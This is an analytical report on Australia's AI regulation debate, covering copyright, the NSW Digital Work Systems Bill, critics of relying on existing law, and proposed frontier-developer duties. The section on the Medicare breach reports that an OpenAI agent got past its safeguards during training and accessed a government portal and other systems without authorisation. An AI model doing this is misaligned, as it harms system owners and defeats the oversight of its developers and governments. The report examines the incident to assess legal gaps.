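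In August 2025 the Productivity Commission asked for views on such an exception. According to Information Age, APRA AMCOS, which manages music rights, and the National Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander Music Office saw this as "a clear preference for weakening copyright protections to benefit AI platforms". In its *Submission to the Productivity Commission Interim Report* (2025), the Media, Entertainment & Arts Alliance, a union for journalists and performers, challenged the economic reasoning behind the inquiry, disputing the assumption that higher productivity automatically raises wages. This is a practical worry for creators, because a technology company could profit from their work without paying them.

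The industry minister, Tim Ayres, immediately said that the government had no plans to change copyright law, and the government later declined to consider the exception. By December the commission also thought a change "premature". It accepted that gaps in licensing, especially for material on the open web, made training harder in Australia than overseas. But it said that licensing markets were developing, and that Australia could become more attractive if foreign courts read their own exceptions narrowly. It recommended that the government monitor licensing, creators' incomes and foreign court rulings for three years before deciding whether to hold a review.

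### The New South Wales workplace law

New South Wales has changed an existing law to cover AI, and businesses objected to that too. The Digital Work Systems Bill amended the state's Work Health and Safety Act 2011 to require employers to ensure that the AI, algorithms and digital platforms they use to allocate, monitor or pace work do not endanger workers. The bill also gave union officials new powers to inspect these systems.

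Ten business groups, including the Business Council of Australia, opposed the bill in a joint statement. They warned that union access would put sensitive personal data at risk and undermine major projects, according to Dynamic Business. Parliament passed the bill with amendments on 12 February 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *NSW becomes first Australian state to regulate digital safety risks*. HRD's *NSW passes controversial Digital Work Systems Bill amid warnings from safety experts* reports a vote of 20 to 17. Unions NSW welcomed the bill in *New bill protects workers from AI excesses* (2026) for making employers explicitly responsible when digital systems harm workers.

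The NSW Digital Work Systems Bill is, in form, the kind of targeted amendment that the Tech Council recommends, but employers expect it to be costly, mainly because of its requirements and the access it gives unions. In *Passage of fundamentally flawed and unwarranted Digital Work Systems Bill in NSW*, Ai Group also complained that the state now had different rules from the rest of Australia. Five months earlier, Brennan and colleagues had warned that leaving AI's harms to existing law without updating it nationally risked creating such a patchwork.

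## What do critics say existing laws cannot do?

Most critics accept the Tech Council's first claim, that existing laws already apply to AI. But they argue that these laws often address harm too late, or hold the company using a system responsible when the company that built it could have prevented the harm. They disagree about how to fix these problems.

Of these critics, the Law Council of Australia, which represents the legal profession, is closest to the Tech Council's position. In its September 2025 submission on the Productivity Commission's interim report, it supported reviewing existing law for gaps, wanted any gaps filled with technology-neutral solutions, and opposed a comprehensive AI Act. But it rejected the proposed pause on the mandatory guardrails because AI was changing fast and spreading through the whole economy. Opposing an AI Act is compatible with rejecting the pause,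 since Option 1 in the government's 2024 proposals would have put the guardrails into existing statutes.

The Human Technology Institute also prefers technology-neutral law by default. But Davis, Sacher and Santow (2025), in *Submission to the Productivity Commission*, called for a framework law on high-risk AI, much like Option 2. This law would set standard definitions and rules, which other statutes could depart from where necessary. They argued that amending old laws one by one could not produce consistent definitions across the economy.

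Toby Walsh favours protections like Europe's, and the Human Rights Law Centre asked the 2024 Senate committee for a law on the European model. The independent senator David Pocock, a member of the committee, wanted the government to "go further, faster", according to AAP's *Australia needs an AI law to stop copyright pirates*. Coalition senators worried that extra rules would hold back business productivity. The Monash computer scientist Geoff Webb partly agrees with the Tech Council because he opposes rules that single out AI.

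### Gap analysis is too slow

The Gradient Institute, a nonprofit that researches and assesses AI systems, criticized gap analysis most directly. It was responding to the Productivity Commission, but the Tech Council recommends much the same method. The institute's *Advanced AI Demands More than the Standard Regulatory Playbook* (2025) asks readers to replace "AI" in the commission's recommendations with a new form of transport that engineers understand well and whose abilities are fixed. The institute argued that the recommendations would still make sense, and that this showed the commission had treated all AI as a conventional technology.

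The institute accepted the commission's method for older kinds of AI, such as the credit-scoring models banks have used for decades, but objected to using it for the most advanced general-purpose systems, whose abilities change unpredictably. It cited the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, a scientific review, which said future advances could be "anything from slow to extremely rapid". A review of current uses could be out of date before Parliament acts on it, and people will find new uses after the review ends. Pausing the guardrails in the meantime assumes the delay is safe.

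The government's record gives this objection some support. By December 2025, two and a half years after the first discussion paper, the Productivity Commission knew of only three completed reviews.

The best reply is that a gap analysis need not take so long. Davis and colleagues proposed a quick review of the areas where AI poses the greatest risks, rather than a search of all of Australian law for deficiencies, which they thought a mistake. A technology-neutral law also needs less updating, because a ban on sex discrimination covers next year's hiring software as well as this year's. This is a good answer for familiar harms, but it is less convincing for dangers that no legislator had in mind, such as a program that breaks into a computer system without anyone telling it to.

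The Gradient Institute mainly asked for a national body to study AI's capabilities and risks, so that governments could regulate with better knowledge and step in quickly when necessary. It did not conclude that Australia needed broad mandatory rules immediately.

### Regulators lack the expertise

Existing regulators can enforce the law only if they can work out what an AI system did. The Gradient Institute doubted that they could do this for advanced AI, because even developers "understand little about how their models operate internally". A regulator that knows consumer law well may still be unable to tell whether a chatbot's dangerous answer was a rare accident or a fault the developer should have found.

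Government agencies have had trouble keeping track of their own AI systems. Davis and colleagues cited a 2025 audit that found the Australian Taxation Office had not completed data ethics assessments for 74% of the 43 AI models it had in operation. The audit looked at the tax office as a user of AI, so it is only indirect evidence about regulators.

The Tech Council's answer is to build expertise in every regulator, with help from a central advisory body. The government has done part of this through the AI Safety Institute. By July 2026, according to the Australian Government, the institute had begun testing frontier systems, set up research partnerships with CSIRO and finished a project with the Gradient Institute on the risks of many AI agents interacting. Joseph Mitchell of the Australian Council of Trade Unions called the AI Safety Institute a "vital tool for all regulators", according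 to techpartner.news' *AI Safety Institute to ensure AI company compliance*.

The institute weakens the objection, but it is not a regulator. It can tell the consumer regulator that a model is unsafe, but the regulator can act only if its own legislation gives it the power. Expert advice also does little to help an agency with too few investigators. Davis and colleagues therefore asked for regulators to get more powers and money as well as more skills.

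### Rules for each use miss the model's developer

Suppose a bank, a clinic and an employer build services on the same general-purpose model, which has a flaw that makes it invent facts about people. Under the existing-law approach, three regulators might each investigate a different deployer. None of the deployers can fix the model, and its developer may have no direct dealings with the people harmed.

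In its second objection to treating advanced AI like other technologies, the Gradient Institute accepted that regulators can manage the risks of a narrow system through its use, but argued that this fails for a model that people use for many tasks, some of which nobody expected. Looking at each use separately could also miss a danger in the model itself.

The Tech Council can reply that the deployer usually knows more than the developer about how a model is used. A hospital knows whether a doctor checks the model's answers, but the developer may not. Existing law also reaches developers in some cases, such as when they mislead customers about what a model can do. Rules for every general-purpose model could also burden ordinary tools, which was one of the Productivity Commission's reasons for opposing the mandatory guardrails.

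These replies justify keeping duties on deployers, but not exempting developers from a duty to test for faults that only developers can fix. The Tech Council conceded in 2023 that the law left responsibility unclear when several companies were involved. It could accept developer duties limited to the most powerful models without giving up its case against an AI Act.

### The law acts after the harm

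In the hiring example, the rejected applicant had to suspect discrimination, complain and then prove what the program had done. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) lists similar problems with existing British protections, including the difficulty of identifying the cause of a harm, uncertain legal liability and the lack of an effective remedy.

Davis and colleagues cited Robodebt as an Australian example of late remedies. The government scheme used a crude algorithm to send people debt notices. It was expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years, but payouts to those affected reached A$2.4 billion, a figure that does not measure the distress the scheme caused. Robodebt did not use AI, and the government ran it, so an AI Act aimed at companies might not have stopped it. But it shows how far an automated system can spread an error before courts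 intervene.

The strongest answer is that technology-neutral law can also prevent harm. Employers already have to manage risks to their workers before anyone gets hurt, and New South Wales has applied that duty to digital work systems. The federal government proposes a similar approach for online services, amending the Online Safety Act to add a digital duty of care. In November, the Senate Environment and Communications Legislation Committee's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026) reviewed provisions that include risk assessments and protections for children.

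Preventing harm from AI requires Parliament to create new duties, but it does not require an AI Act. The Tech Council's claim that existing law already covers AI is not a reason to reject new duties. Preventive duties help only with the risks they cover. A duty to protect children from harmful material, for example, would not make anyone test a hiring program for sex bias.

### The statutes are out of date

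The government has been trying for years to modernise the Privacy Act, which Parliament passed in 1988. The Attorney-General's Department published a major review in 2022, and the government committed to most of the reforms. In September 2025 Davis and colleagues described the process as slow and unfinished, and urged the government to proceed with the second set of changes. Ten months later the government was still only promising to consult on them, according to Capital Brief's *Federal government unveils AI safety priorities*. The government's planned framework for automated federal decisions also follows an older proposal, from the royal commission on Robodebt.

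The Tech Council agrees that privacy law is outdated, and can fairly reply that an AI Act would not fix it. If the Privacy Act gives people too little control over their information, that is also true when a company stores the information in an ordinary database. Davis and colleagues want both an AI Act and reform of older laws, so this reply is stronger against people who see an AI Act as a substitute for that reform.

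Copyright is different because people disagree about whether the law is out of date. The Law Council thought AI training was a new challenge but copyright law probably did not need major reform, since it had adapted to new technology before. The Tech Council wants it loosened, and creators' groups do not. A gap analysis can describe this conflict, but Parliament has to decide whose interests matter more.

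The objection does expose a practical weakness in the existing-law approach, which depends on Parliament updating many statutes on time. Each update needs its own review, minister and bill.

### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an AI agent belonging to OpenAI, the American developer of ChatGPT, entered the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service Portal, a government website for health statistics. The model had got past its safeguards during training, according to CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), which draws on official releases and coverage by the Guardian and Reuters, reports that the agent also reached three other systems. OpenAI knew about the incident in August but did not tell the government until mid-September.

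Albanese called the effect on personal privacy "minor" and said the agent did not seem to have obtained anyone's personal details. The ministers complained mainly about the intrusion itself and the delay.

The government published its review's recommendations without the findings, so there is no public official account of which laws applied. Some parts of the answer are still fairly clear:

- **Criminal law.** The Criminal Code forbids unauthorised access to restricted computer data, but the offence generally depends on a person who intended the access and knew that it was unauthorised. OpenAI said the incident was unintentional, and the Guardian reported that it would not face criminal penalties.
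- **Privacy law.** Sparke Helmore's *Autonomous AI and unauthorised access*, a law firm's general guide, mentions data breach notices and a possible claim for serious invasion of privacy. Both are of little use if the agent took no personal information. The duty to give notice also normally falls on the organisation that holds the information, which here was the victim.
- **Cyber security law.** The *Cyber Security Act 2024* (2024) has a part on reporting ransomware. It concerns payments to extortionists, so it does not cover a developer whose agent breaks in without demanding money.

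The clearest gap was that Australian law did not require a developer to warn the government promptly when its model broke into someone else's system. Reporting laws generally rely on the victim to discover an attack, but in this case the developer knew first. Australian law also did not specifically require frontier developers to keep a model secure during training, before release or deployment.

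The mandatory guardrails might not have filled these gaps either. They covered testing and risk management, but none of the ten specifically required incidents to be reported to the government, and the proposed monitoring was for systems already in use. The breach is therefore better evidence for special duties on frontier developers than for the guardrails or an AI Act covering every high-risk use.

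The government may be partly to blame for the breach. Afterwards, it ordered departments to urgently review the security of outdated computer systems, CNA reported. Better security would also help against human intruders, and it needs no new AI law. The broader danger was foreseeable too. Ten months before the breach, *Horizon 2* (2025), a submission on the national cyber security strategy by the charity Good Ancestors, had urged the government to address AI risks.

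### The review and the planned duties

Albanese ordered a rapid review in September and released its 18 recommendations on 10 November. The government accepted all of them, but several only ask officials to consider or explore a change. According to Bot Mutiny, the main legal recommendations were to:

- consider mandatory reporting, with deadlines, of AI safety incidents, including misaligned behaviour, in which a system acts against its developers' intentions;
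- explore ways to encourage prompt reports of incidents and near misses, such as legal protection for developers and others who disclose them;
- consider criminal penalties for extreme breaches of regulation, a new "failure to prevent" offence, or both.

The new offence would apply when a model does harm and its developer "fails to take reasonable steps to prevent that harm". Prosecutors would not need to find a person who meant to break in, because they could examine the developer's precautions instead. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said that nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". Walsh wanted the people in charge of AI companies to be criminally liable, because the companies were too rich for fines to deter them.

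The recommendations did not themselves create any duty or set a date for one, as EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) pointed out. On the same day, however, the government announced six proposed duties for frontier AI companies. Bot Mutiny lists them. Companies would have to:

1. keep security controls in place throughout development and deployment;
2. identify and manage serious risks from their models;
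3. notify the government rapidly of incidents;
4. allow independent evaluation of their models;
5. maintain and publish safety and security frameworks;
6. respond to new standards and rules as the technology changes.

The first and third duties match the gaps the breach exposed. The fourth would let outsiders look for problems before an incident. The sixth partly addresses the Gradient Institute's worry about fast change, because the government could update the standards as models improve.

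A new AI safety regulator would enforce the duties and could impose "significant" penalties. White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* reports that it would work with the AI Safety Institute on technical oversight. That arrangement partly answers the Tech Council's fear of siloed expertise, although the new regulator would still have to cooperate with the regulators for privacy, consumer protection and other fields.

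The duties would apply to developers of the most advanced models that seek to operate in Australia, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026). They would probably not apply to most Australian companies that build products on other firms' models. The government said the framework was meant to build trust and attract investment, while the Tech Council predicted that AI-specific rules would have the opposite effect. Neither prediction has been tested yet. The government plans to introduce the legislation in 2027, and its effects will depend largely on how it defines frontier AI.

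Defenders of the existing-law approach can claim some credit because, after a failure revealed a gap, officials reviewed it in about two months and the government proposed rules for a small group of companies. But the review came after an intrusion, and if the agent had done serious damage, it would have been too late for the people affected.

### What the parliamentary committee recommended

The Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, which Parliament set up in August 2026 with members from both major parties, had already asked for stronger oversight in a letter to Albanese on 12 October. It recommended placing independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents. It also wanted security agencies to have early access to new models as a condition of companies training them in Australia, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent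 safety checks of AI companies* (2026). Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the committee that the company would support mandatory incident reporting.

The committee's final report in November made more than 40 recommendations. According to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*, the report noted the planned safety regulator and called for a permanent parliamentary committee to monitor AI as it develops.

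The committee reportedly took different approaches to existing laws in different fields. On copyright, it evidently thought current arrangements were failing creators. It wanted AI companies to pay when they train models on Australian work, with a mechanism to make payment easier to enforce and penalties for companies that do not comply. On workplaces, it heard that staff often felt managers had imposed AI on them, but it recommended that the government encourage earlier consultation. These recommendations could be carried out by amending existing laws and do not amount to a case for a general AI Act. The government had not yet adopted them when the report came out.

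### The Tech Council's position since July 2026

It is unclear whether the Tech Council has changed its position since Albanese's July speech. Its last documented view on an AI Act is from August 2025, when Kassabgi said Australia did not need one. Since then, the Tech Council has appointed a new chief executive, and the government has proposed a regulator and duties specific to AI.

Statements by individual companies do not establish the Tech Council's position. Microsoft supported a national framework in July, before the Medicare review, and Kwon spoke only for OpenAI. The Tech Council could support incident reporting as a targeted change that fills a proven gap. Supporting the regulator would be harder to reconcile with the council's earlier advice.
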